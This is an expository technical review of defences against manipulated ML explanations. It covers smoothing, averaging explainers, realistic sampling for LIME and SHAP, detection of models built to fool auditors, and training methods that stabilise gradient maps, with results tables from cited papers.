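Gan and colleagues then tried manipulating the explanations for 100 ImageNet images. The table gives the average difference per pixel between the final map and the attacker's target, so higher is better for the defender. The explainer MASK searches for a small region that matters to the prediction.

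| Explainer | No defence | MeTFA, attacker unaware | MeTFA, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

For CAM, an attacker who knew about MeTFA recovered more than half of the effect that MeTFA had removed. For LRP and MASK, knowing about MeTFA made almost no difference, although MeTFA had given MASK little protection.

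The aware attacker could have been stronger. Its objective also required the ordinary, undefended map to match the target, even though the defender would never look at that map. Without this requirement, the attacker would have had more freedom to attack the defended map.

The meaning of a map's distance from the attacker's target depends on the attack. In the CAM and MASK attacks, the attacker first changed the predicted label and then tried to make the map look like the untouched image's map, so a map far from that target is a useful warning. In the LRP attack, the prediction stayed the same and the target was arbitrary, so a greater distance from the target does not show that the original explanation was recovered. Smoothing also adds to the distance, because a smoothed map differs somewhat from an unsmoothed target even without an attack.

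MeTFA takes the median score across noisy copies of the input. A median is robust to bad scores only while they are a minority, so MeTFA helps only if the noise breaks the manipulation in most of the copies.

### Averaging different explainers

Rieger and Hansen vary the explainer and leave the image as it is. They scale each explainer's map so that its scores add up to 1, then average the maps. Their argument assumes that a true explanation exists, and uses an identity from statistics:

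average error of the explainers = error of the averaged map + disagreement between the explainers

All three terms are mean squared differences. Suppose a pixel's true score is 0.5 and two explainers give it 0.7 and 0.3. Each has a squared error of 0.04, but the average of their scores is correct. If both give 0.7, they don't disagree, and averaging doesn't reduce the error. If they give 0.7 and 0.6, the explainers' mean squared error is 0.025 and the averaged score's squared error is 0.0225, so averaging removes only a tenth of the error.

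Adding explainers helps little if their errors are similar. Averaging three explainers whose errors are equally large and have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 leaves 87% of a single explainer's squared error, and averaging an unlimited number would still leave 80%. The identity also compares the averaged map only with the typical explainer, so the best single explainer may still be better than the average.

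The same reasoning applies to an attack, with the original maps in place of the true explanation. The attacker needs one change to the image that moves all the maps in the desired direction. Rieger and Hansen found that this is hard. Images altered to fool Guided Backpropagation had much less effect on LRP.

Their main test averaged the gradient map, Guided Backpropagation and LRP for 100 ImageNet images on VGG-16. The attacker knew the network and the exact mixture. The attack raised the correlation with the target map by 0.74 for the gradient map, 0.77 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.81 for LRP, but by 0.54 for the average. Overlap with the target's top 10% of pixels rose by between 0.40 and 0.49 for single explainers and by 0.24 for the average. By mean squared error, the average was barely better than the gradient map.

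Another attack tried to remove all importance from a square covering a quarter of the image. The average kept 14% of the square's original importance, a clear improvement on the 1% to 6% that single explainers kept, but the attacker still removed most of the importance.

The comparison may also overstate the average's robustness. The attack on the average altered the images much less, with a mean squared change of 0.0013, against 0.0027 for the gradient map and 0.0110 for Guided Backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence of robustness. But a smaller change is usually a weaker attack, and a fair test would alter the images by the same amount for every explainer.

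*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) tested averaging on 500 ImageNet images and five networks, with random noise rather than an attacker. It also tested averaging weights chosen separately for each image to minimise the average change in the map over 50 random perturbations. The table shows estimated max-sensitivity (lower is better).

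| Network | Best single explainer | Plain average | Weights chosen for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.65 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| AlexNet | 0.51 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.61 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.99 (SmoothGrad) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.74 (SmoothGrad) | 0.85 | 0.63 |

A single explainer beat the plain average on four of the five networks. On VGG-16, the seven explainers in the mixture had an average sensitivity of 1.01, so the plain average was much steadier than the typical explainer but less steady than the best one. This is consistent with the identity.

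The chosen weights did better than any single explainer on every network. But minimising sensitivity alone is risky, because a constant explainer would get all the weight. In a separate test on DenseNet-121, weights chosen only for stability gave an infidelity of 2.68, slightly worse than SmoothGrad's 2.60, while weights chosen for both stability and low infidelity gave 2.51. Decker and colleagues recommend the combined version as the default. Since the weights depend on the submitted image, an attacker could also try to manipulate them, and a test with random noise does not cover that kind of attack.

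Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, found less benefit from combining explainers on tabular data. They combined DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input), Integrated Gradients and LRP. When they made small, realistic changes to the inputs, the combined explanation was about as stable as the average of its members. They treat as a general rule that a combination cannot be more stable than its most stable member. The MobileNetV2 result suggests otherwise, though it is based on a different measure of stability.

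Vascotto and colleagues also point out that averaging explainers' scores can hide an important feature. If three explainers give a feature scores of v, v and −2v, the average is zero, although all three rate it as important. Their alternative ranks features by absolute score, averages the ranks across explainers, and penalises a feature when the explainers disagree about its sign.

### When explainers share their errors

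The gradient map, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and Integrated Gradients all send a signal backwards through the same network. An attacker who alters only the image may find it hard to change all their maps at once. A supplier who can retrain the network has an easier task, because all the explainers depend on the network's weights. Rieger and Hansen accept that attacks through retraining carry over from one explainer to the others, and they limit their defence to altered inputs.

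*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes networks trained so that their gradients pointed to an arbitrary patch in the top left corner of every image, with no loss of accuracy. The training targeted only the plain gradient, but it also made the SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps uninterpretable, so averaging the three would have combined three bad maps.

Adding explainers that don't use gradients should make the errors more varied, but these explainers can also share a weakness. *MESD* (2026), a measure of how fairly explanations serve different groups of people, uses a weighted average of explainers such as SHAP and LIME. Both query the model on off-manifold inputs, which are unlike real data, so a supplier who exploits those queries may be able to fool both at once.

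## Explaining a model that may have been built to mislead

Most of the defences described so far do not help when the supplier may have built the model to mislead. Averaging explanations over noisy copies of an honest loan application only makes the explanation of a misleading model more stable, and retraining would replace the model that the auditor needs to explain.

A model can behave differently on an explainer's synthetic queries than on real data, so the defences either make the queries more like real data or discount anything that cannot be confirmed on real data.

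### Why LIME and SHAP leave the data

With tabular data, LIME creates its queries by adding random noise to each feature separately. SHAP replaces the values of some features with values from other records. Neither method checks whether the resulting combination of values could occur.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, give the example of a data set that records the size and price of houses. To explain the output for a large house, SHAP may keep the size and fill in real prices from small houses, which are lower than any large house costs.

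One fix is to fill in only prices that large houses have, but Sarpong and Commey point out that this changes the Shapley values unless the features are independent. For example, if a model uses only size and the explainer hides the size but keeps the price, the price still indicates roughly how large the house is. Price therefore gets some credit even though the model doesn't use it. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) describe the fix as controversial for this reason in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*.

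### Sampling closer to real cases

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replace the random noise and gap-filling with a data generator, a program that learns from real records and produces new ones like them. They call the resulting explainers gLIME and gSHAP. The best of the three generators they tried was a set of random decision trees. To make a record, it follows a randomly chosen tree from root to leaf, setting feature values along the way, and draws the remaining values from those observed in that leaf. For example, if large houses have their own leaf, a generated large house gets its price from real large houses.

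They tested the method on three data sets: COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) and Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities). For each, they built a model that decided real cases using only one sensitive feature, race or sex, and hid this from explainers. The table shows how often each explainer ranked the sensitive feature first. It includes IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, without fitting a linear model. The second column gives the explainer whose queries the model was prepared for.

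| Explainer | Model prepared for | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | LIME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gLIME (trees) | LIME | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| gLIME (trees) | gLIME (trees) | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| SHAP | SHAP | 43% | 10% | 18% |
| gSHAP (trees) | SHAP | 93% | 28% | 24% |
| gSHAP (trees) | gSHAP (trees) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| IME | IME | 77% | 67% | 8% |

gLIME did very well on two data sets, even against a supplier who expected it. gSHAP helped only against a supplier who didn't. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that this is because gLIME asks about complete generated records, while gSHAP still combines part of a generated record with part of the real one. IME, with no modification, was more reliable than gSHAP against a prepared supplier.

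The 20% for gSHAP is less bad than it looks. When queries resemble real cases, a supplier finds it hard to hide discrimination without also discriminating less. In a repeat of the COMPAS test, the model prepared for gSHAP used race in only 43% of real cases, so race was the wrong answer for more than half of them. The model prepared for gLIME used race in 54% of cases, yet gLIME had ranked race first in every case. That ranking is good enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the model discriminates, but less good for a defendant who wants to know what decided their own case.

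Every method failed on the Communities and Crime dataset. Many of its 100 features are shares of the same total, such as the percentages of residents from each ethnic group, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think their generators failed to capture these strict relationships. Better sampling also changes the explanations of models that were not built to mislead. gSHAP's scores were almost the same as SHAP's, but gLIME's differed considerably from LIME's.

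Ghalebikesabi and colleagues keep SHAP's way of filling gaps but give more weight to the plausible results. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, estimates the model's output when only the features in a set S are known as

v(S) = Σᵢ dᵢ f(x_S, xᵢ) / Σᵢ dᵢ, with dᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ²)

Here f(x_S, xᵢ) is the model's output when the known features keep their values and the hidden features take theirs from record i. Dᵢ is the distance between the hidden features' true values and their values in record i. Ordinary KernelSHAP weights every record equally.

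Suppose the large house costs 500,000 and two other records supply prices of 480,000 and 120,000. With σ = 100,000, the price of 480,000 gets a weight of 0.96 and the price of 120,000 gets about 0.0000005. The model still receives the implausible query, but its answer to that query hardly counts. Trying a different σ needs no new queries, because only the weights change.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues ran a very small test of this on ten people from COMPAS, with a model that used race on real data and an irrelevant feature on synthetic queries. With σ = 0.5, the irrelevant feature had no effect on the explanation, and race got a larger share of the total score than under KernelSHAP.

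A narrow neighbourhood also shrinks the scores. Suppose a model that isn't built to mislead outputs 1 for one racial group, which makes up half the population, and 0 for everyone else. SHAP gives race a score of 0.5 for a member of that group. With σ = 0.5, people outside the group get at most 1.8% of the weight of people inside it whenever race is hidden, so the score falls to about 0.02. Race is still the only feature with a nonzero score, so its share of the total remains 100%. An auditor should therefore look at shares rather than raw scores.

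Neighbourhood SHAP also answers a different question from SHAP, so the two can give opposite scores that are both correct. In a model of daily bicycle rentals, SHAP gave a positive score to the temperature on a hot day, because warm days bring more rentals than average. Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative score, because among similarly hot days, the hotter ones tend to bring slightly fewer rentals.

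A third approach asks an expert to say which records are possible. In 2022, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, introduced CLIME, a version of LIME that accepts rules written in Boolean logic. It works as follows:

1. The user writes the rules as a formula.
2. A sampling program draws variants that satisfy the formula, each with equal or almost equal probability.
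3. The model labels the variants.
4. CLIME fits a sparse linear model to those labels, with more weight on variants close to the case, as LIME does.

One example uses data on a bank's clients. The rules state that students are unmarried and under 35, and that a client with no previous contact has no recorded outcome from such contact. For one client, LIME's five most important features included three that describe previous contact with the bank. When the rules were applied, only one of the three remained in the top five, and two other features replaced the rest.

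CLIME can also estimate, to a chosen accuracy, how often the linear model agrees with the original on the permitted variants. This protects against a poor approximation but not against a misleading model. If the original gives innocent-looking answers to all the variants, the linear model can match them perfectly without reflecting how the original makes real decisions. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) accept that CLIME reduces this kind of deception but object that it needs handwritten rules and discrete data. The rules also exclude only the impossible cases that their writers anticipated.

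### Looking for answers that don't fit

Carmichael and Scheirer check the model's answers to the explainer's queries without changing the queries themselves. If a model decides real cases by race and synthetic ones by something else, a synthetic case will often get a different decision from the most similar real cases.

Their detector, KNN-CAD, starts from realistic records that the auditor has collected, along with the model's decision on each. For every new query it finds the 15 nearest records and computes

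score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the distance to the neighbours that got the same decision as the query, and d_other is the distance to those that got a different one. In the experiments, each was the distance to the farthest such neighbour. If d_same is 3 and d_other is 1, the score is 0.25, which is suspicious. If no neighbour got the same decision, the score is 0.

Two procedures use these scores. CAD-Detect tests the whole model by comparing the scores of real cases with those of the explainer's queries. It measures the area between the two cumulative distributions, which is how much lower the queries score on average. If real cases average 0.80 and queries average 0.60, the gap is 0.20. CAD-Defend repairs individual explanations by discarding low-scoring queries, drawing replacements until it has enough, and running LIME or SHAP on the resulting set.

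Carmichael and Scheirer used the same three data sets as Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja. They tested two misleading models on COMPAS, two on Communities and Crime, and one on German Credit. The table shows the gap that CAD-Detect measured.

| Data set | LIME, honest | LIME, misleading | SHAP, honest | SHAP, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
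| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

CAD-Detect reportedly found every misleading model without a false alarm. For SHAP this is fairly convincing, since any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 works. For LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, and each of those figures varied by about 0.01 between runs, so an auditor would not know where to set it for a new model. Even models that weren't built to mislead have a gap under LIME, because its queries are further from real data than SHAP's and the models' answers to them look odd.

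CAD-Defend mostly restored the explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well LIME's ranking matched the features a model used on real data. On COMPAS, the figure was 0.31 for an honest model and 0.10 for one of the misleading ones, and filtering brought it back to 0.31. The exception was one of the misleading models on Communities and Crime, where filtering made LIME rank the sensitive feature second more often, but not first.

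An alarm from CAD-Detect is evidence of odd behaviour rather than bad intent, since a company might disguise its model to protect trade secrets or private data. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model that misleads only occasionally, which they expect to be harder to detect.

### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, combine LIME and SHAP by multiplying the two scores for each feature. They had noticed that as a misleading model gets better at separating synthetic queries from real data, SHAP starts to fail earlier and declines gradually, while LIME fails later but abruptly.

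On COMPAS, the product identified the sensitive feature more than 80% of the time until the misleading model's F1 score for this separation reached about 0.75 out of 1. Above that score, the identification rate declined gradually. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the combination is more reliable than either explainer alone.

There are good reasons to doubt that this will last, because multiplying the scores lets one fooled explainer override the other. Suppose LIME gives race 0.40 and income 0.10, while SHAP, which the supplier has fooled, gives them 0.05 and 0.30. The products are 0.02 for race and 0.03 for income, so income ranks first. A plain average, like the one Rieger and Hansen used against altered inputs, would have put race first, with 0.225 against 0.20 for income. Chauhan and colleagues rejected averaging because they thought it would lose information.

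Multiplying the two explainers' scores also loses the sign when both are negative. The paper describes SHAP scores as lying between 0 and 1, but Shapley values can be negative. If a feature scores −0.3 in both explainers, the product is +0.09, as if the feature had counted in the applicant's favour.

More importantly, the misleading models in the test were built to fool LIME or SHAP, not SHLIME. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they did not check how well SHLIME explains models that were not built to mislead.

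### Projecting gradients onto the data

Gradient maps need a different defence because they involve no synthetic queries. They are vulnerable because a gradient includes directions in which real data never vary. Photographs, for example, occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. Training fixes how a model's output changes along the sheet but hardly constrains how it changes off the sheet. Two models can therefore agree on all real data and still have very different gradients.

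Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the sheet. If q₁, …, q_d are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the sheet near the input, the projected map is

ĥ(x) = P h(x), where P = q₁q₁ᵀ + … + q_d q_dᵀ

Two models that agree everywhere on the sheet must change in the same way along it, so their projected gradients are identical.

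Suppose every record has x₁ = x₂. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then give the same output on every record, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The data vary only along (1, 1)/√2, so P, the matrix that projects onto that direction, is 2 × 2 with 0.5 in every entry. It maps both gradients to (0.5, 0.5).

A supplier can no longer choose which of the two features appears important, but an auditor also can't find out which one the model uses. This may not matter for existing cases, where both models give the same decisions. It matters if the two features later differ, because for a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, f outputs 1 and g outputs 0. Filling in SHAP's missing feature values with ones that fit the known features has the same effect here, and also splits the credit equally.

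The loss is limited to features that vary together in the data. Anders and colleagues describe a lender whose model has a weight of 0.9 on sex, 0.1 on income and 0 on tax paid, where tax is always 40% of income. The projected gradient is (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). The projection spreads income's weight across income and tax, but sex keeps its full 0.9 because it varies independently of the other two. Any model that gives the same outputs on these data has the same projected gradient, so the lender cannot hide the discrimination.

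With real images, nobody knows the exact shape of the sheet. Anders and colleagues estimated it in two ways. On MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), they found the training images nearest to the input and fitted a flat surface to them. For FashionMNIST, they used 200 neighbours and kept 30 directions out of 784. This didn't work on CIFAR-10 because the nearest images were not slight variations of the input. There they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short code and rebuild it, and took the directions in which the rebuilt image changes most as the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

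Anders and colleagues then tested networks with manipulated explanations, whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the originals'. The plain maps closely matched a false target, with an SSIM of around 0.8, while the projected maps looked much like those of the original network. When they manipulated the projected maps directly, these still resembled the target far less than plain maps did. That was partly inevitable, because a map confined to 30 directions cannot take on an arbitrary shape. A more informative test would be whether the projected map stayed close to the original network's.

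The guarantee also requires exact agreement everywhere on the sheet, but an auditor can only compare outputs at a finite number of points. If a ripple of height 0.01, like the one in the sine model, ran along the sheet, two models could agree to within 0.01 everywhere and still have very different projected gradients.

### What the defender needs

All of these defences except SHLIME require the auditor to know what real data look like, from a good sample, a good generator or an expert's rules. The supplier often holds the data, and a dishonest supplier could hand over a misleading selection. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

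The number of features may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. KNN-CAD worked almost as well on COMPAS with a tenth of the records, but COMPAS has only seven features. On Communities and Crime, which has 100, gLIME never ranked the sensitive feature first, and CAD-Detect had almost no margin for LIME. Distances between records also become less meaningful as the number of features grows, which affects both KNN-CAD and Neighbourhood SHAP. For ImageNet photographs, Anders and colleagues say that estimating the sheet is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

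Most of the evidence for LIME and SHAP comes from these three small tabular datasets, and from models that decided real cases using only one sensitive feature. A lender whose model gives race a small weight among many other features would be harder to expose. The tests also assumed unlimited queries. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, LIME sent 5,000 queries for each explanation, and the two researchers advise auditors to spread queries out to avoid making the supplier suspicious.

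*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) argues that earlier explanation defences cannot rule out more sophisticated attackers, and that similar approaches had already failed to protect predictions from attackers who adapted to them. How far this applies to each defence here is an open question. The clearest evidence for caution is Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's own test, in which gSHAP's success on COMPAS fell from 93% to 20% once the supplier had prepared for it.

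## Changing the model instead of the explainer

A developer who controls training can instead produce a model whose explanations move less in the first place, which can protect against doctored inputs.

### Flattening the network

Dombrowski and colleagues build on their limit for the gradient map, which can move by at most H* times the length of the path between the two inputs. H* is an upper limit on the Hessian's Frobenius norm, ‖H‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and a second theorem shows how training can lower it. For a fully connected network with n layers that uses softplus in place of ReLU,

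‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) × Σₘ ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖² × ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖Wₙ‖

where Wₘ holds the weights of layer m and the sum runs over the layers. With two layers whose weights each have norm 2, and β = 10, the limit is 2.5 × (8 + 16) = 60. Halving the weights lowers it to 5, while halving β only halves it.

The formula can guide training, but its limit on the Hessian norm is too loose to be a useful guarantee. The network in the experiments has six layers and an average weight norm of about 30. If every layer had that norm, the limit would be above 10¹⁸, while the measured Hessian norm of a softplus version was about 500.

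The theorem suggests two measures: weight decay and training with softplus from the start. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and many developers already use it because it improves accuracy. If the network is trained with softplus, the explainer describes the same network that makes the decisions, so Rieger and Hansen's objection to softplus copies does not apply.

The third measure adds the squared norm of the Hessian H to the training loss. Computing the whole Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image would take a backward pass for each of its 3,072 input values, so Dombrowski and colleagues draw a random Gaussian vector v and compute ‖Hv‖² instead. This equals the squared norm on average, with a typical error of about 6% for a single draw.

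The next table shows the effect on CIFAR-10. The last column is the Pearson correlation between gradient maps before and after adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range.

| Training | Test accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| Weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| Weight decay and softplus (β = 10) | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| The same, with a mild Hessian penalty | 88.2% | 0.73 |
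| The same, with a penalty 100 times stronger | 86.5% | 0.88 |
| The same, with a penalty 10,000 times stronger | 82.7% | 0.90 |

The mild penalty lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point, and the strongest lowers it by about six points. As the penalty gets stronger, most of the gain in stability comes before the large losses in accuracy.

Dombrowski and colleagues then compared five explainers on the network with no measures and on the one with the mild penalty, again using 2.5% noise:

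| Explainer | Original network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Retraining makes every explainer steadier, but the original network is a weak baseline because it had no weight decay. The gradient map improves from 0.45 on a network with ordinary weight decay to 0.73 on the robust network. The choice of explainer mattered more than the retraining, since LRP on the original network was steadier than the gradient map on the robust one.

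The paper calls the noisy images "adversarially perturbed", but the noise is random, with no search for a damaging change. The test also suits the Hessian penalty unusually well, because for small noise the squared change in the gradient is proportional to ‖Hv‖² for a random v, the quantity the penalty reduces. An attacker would instead look for the most curved direction, which random noise mostly misses.

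### Training a model to match its smoothed explanation

Tang and colleagues tested their method, Adversarial Training on Explanations (ATEX), against an attacker. They present it as an alternative to selecting or designing a more stable explainer, and cite work by Yeh and colleagues and by Levine and colleagues as examples of that approach.

A model can be trained directly for stable explanations by penalising any difference between an image's map and its neighbours' maps, but Tang and colleagues see two problems with this. The maps consist of first derivatives, so training on them requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. The penalty would also treat the model's current map as correct, although it may be noisy.

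ATEX works on the model's outputs instead. Suppose a model has the form f(x) = σ(φᵀx), where φ is a fixed direction and σ is any increasing function. Its gradient is σ′(φᵀx)φ, which may grow or shrink but always points along φ, so the ranking of the features never changes. ATEX fine-tunes a trained model towards this form around each training image:

1. Compute the image's SmoothGrad map, move the image a random distance along the map's direction, and record the original model's output there.
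2. From that point, move a random distance at right angles to the map.
3. Train the new model to give, at the second point, the output that the original model gave at the first.

If the model's output stays constant when the input moves at right angles to the explanation map, the gradient must point along the map. This requires only outputs and first derivatives. A separate loss term keeps the new model's outputs on the training images close to the original's.

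In the sine model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(200x₂), SmoothGrad with noise of 0.02 gives a map of almost exactly (1, 0) at the origin. Suppose the first move leads to (0.05, 0), where the original model outputs 0.050, and the second to (0.05, 0.03), where it outputs 0.047. ATEX trains the new model to output 0.050 at the second point. Enough examples like this would remove the ripple from the new model, and its plain gradient would become (1, 0).

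So ATEX is more a way of building SmoothGrad into the model than an alternative to it. Tang and colleagues found that the new model's plain gradient maps resembled the original model's SmoothGrad maps more closely than the original model's plain gradient maps did.

The tests used an untargeted attack, meant to suppress the 50 most important pixels, and a targeted attack, meant to draw importance to a random 5-by-5-pixel square. The table gives results for the largest change to the input, 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

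| Dataset and attack | Rank correlation, ATEX | Rank correlation, softplus only | Top-K overlap, ATEX | Top-K overlap, softplus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untargeted | 0.686 | 0.536 | 0.702 | 0.484 |
| Fashion-MNIST, targeted | 0.710 | 0.540 | 0.667 | 0.502 |
| MNIST, untargeted | 0.783 | 0.705 | 0.808 | 0.676 |
| MNIST, targeted | 0.785 | 0.708 | 0.766 | 0.678 |

ATEX won 23 of the 24 comparisons across three attack sizes. It lost on MNIST under the smallest targeted attack, where its top-K overlap was 0.699 against 0.732. Accuracy stayed at about 99% on MNIST but fell on Fashion-MNIST from 88.4% at the weakest training setting to 87.0% at the strongest.

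Tang and colleagues set the training distances equal to the size of the attack, which a real defender would have to guess. Each attack was therefore tested on a network trained for exactly that size. This probably explains an odd result on MNIST, where the largest untargeted attack left more of the top pixels in place (0.808) than the smallest did (0.760).

A bigger limitation is that Tang and colleagues compared ATEX with the same kind of softplus network without it, but not with SmoothGrad, Sparsified SmoothGrad or the explainers of Yeh and colleagues. Their results show that ATEX improves on a softplus network, but they don't show whether changing the model works better than choosing a stable explainer.

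### A penalty and a smoothing method in one paper

Wang and colleagues come closer to that comparison because they tested both kinds of defence on the same data. Their training penalty, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), targets the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures curvature in the most curved direction. An attacker would want to use that direction, so the largest eigenvalue is in principle a better target than the Frobenius norm. Their explainer-side method, Uniform Gradient, averages gradients over points spread evenly around the input and needs no retraining.

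In a ReLU network, the class scores have no curvature within a facet, so SSR uses the Hessian of the training loss. With W as the table of gradients of the class scores and p as the vector of predicted probabilities, it is

H ≈ W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

For ten classes, the eigenvalue calculation needs only a 10 × 10 table instead of a 3,072 × 3,072 one.

For two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w₁ − w₂‖², where w₁ and w₂ are the gradients of the two scores. SSR therefore mainly penalises large gradients, which makes it look less like a penalty on curvature, and it never measures the jumps between facets. A network can also lower the penalty by becoming more confident, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

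The comparison on CIFAR-10 used a ResNet-20 and attacks that changed each value by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. It included adversarial training and IG-NORM, an earlier method that penalises changes in Integrated Gradients. The table shows the cosine distance between maps before and after the top-K attack, where 0 means they point in the same direction and 1 means they are at right angles. The averages here are the areas under a curve reported by Wang and colleagues, divided by three.

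| Training | Hours per pass through the data | Training accuracy | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| SSR | 0.18 | 81.2% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training | 0.24 | 82.9% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| IG-NORM | 0.44 | 49.5% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

On this dataset, retraining worked better than smoothing. SSR reduced the gradient map's distance from 0.23 to 0.15, while smoothing the ordinary network reduced it only to 0.21 or 0.22. IG-NORM produced by far the steadiest maps, but its network got only about half of its training images right, so explanations of its predictions are of little use.

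Smoothing did much better on ImageNet. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the distance was 0.31 for the gradient map, 0.16 for SmoothGrad and 0.14 for Uniform Gradient. Wang and colleagues suggest that image size plays a part, but they also smoothed far more on ImageNet. Uniform Gradient's radius was 20% of each image's pixel range on ImageNet but four grey levels on CIFAR-10, which is smaller than the perturbations in two of the four attacks.

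They did not train an ImageNet network with SSR, but they did test one that someone else had adversarially trained, and its plain gradient map moved by only 0.10. Levine and colleagues had found almost no benefit from adversarial training on MNIST, so its effect seems to depend on the network and training settings.

The attacks on smoothed maps may have been weak. When Wang and colleagues attacked only the plain gradient on ImageNet and then computed SmoothGrad maps of the altered images, the distance was again 0.16. An attack aimed directly at SmoothGrad should change those maps more than one aimed at the plain gradient. But the two figures come from different types of attack, so this is only a hint.

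One NeurIPS reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper objected that it ran adversarial training and IG-NORM at only one setting each, when stronger settings would have increased robustness and somewhat reduced accuracy. Another found the results hard to interpret because the paper reported no measure of variability. A third considered SSR much weaker than IG-NORM and not much faster, though that comparison leaves out IG-NORM's accuracy.

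### Raising the learning rate

The simplest proposal so far is to raise the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) do this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* without changing the training loss or the network.

For a single weight w with the loss ½cw², where c is the curvature, a step with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηc). The weight therefore approaches the minimum only if c is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, training cannot settle anywhere with a curvature above 20. A higher rate rules out more of the sharply curved solutions, until training fails. The best results come from rates just short of that point, which researchers call the edge of stability.

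This concerns curvature with respect to the weights, while explanations depend on the input. The two are related because the first layer multiplies the input by its weights, so a small change to either can have a similar effect. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine earlier results to prove that higher learning rates lower input curvature on average. The proof assumes, among other things, that a certain signal-to-noise ratio inside the network does not fall as the learning rate rises, which they checked on a three-layer MNIST network. The quantity they bound has the same form as Wang and colleagues' approximate Hessian, so their result, too, is largely a limit on gradient size.

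They compared seven training methods on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity is the distance between gradient maps, scaled to length 1, before and after an attack, so lower is better.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
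| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The high learning rate gave almost the same accuracy as the gradient penalty and was at least as stable, while the penalty made training about four times slower. For the vision transformer, Mehrpanah and colleagues had to set the final layer's learning rate to a tenth of the rate used for the other layers to keep training stable.

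Much of their case against earlier methods is that explicit penalties and adversarial training need extra passes through the network at every step. They also doubt that softplus would help vision transformers much, since these normally use smooth activations already. Their strongest evidence is in the third row, where swapping softplus into an already trained ResNet-50 gave perfectly stable maps but an accuracy of 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. β-smoothing uses such a copy only for the explanation, so the original model's predictions would be unchanged, but this copy had become a different model, as Rieger and Hansen feared.

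The headline result may be overstated. The ordinary network used a deliberately low learning rate, partly because several of the rival methods fail at higher ones. The higher rate also raised accuracy by six percentage points, so a developer who tunes the rate for accuracy may already have much of the benefit.

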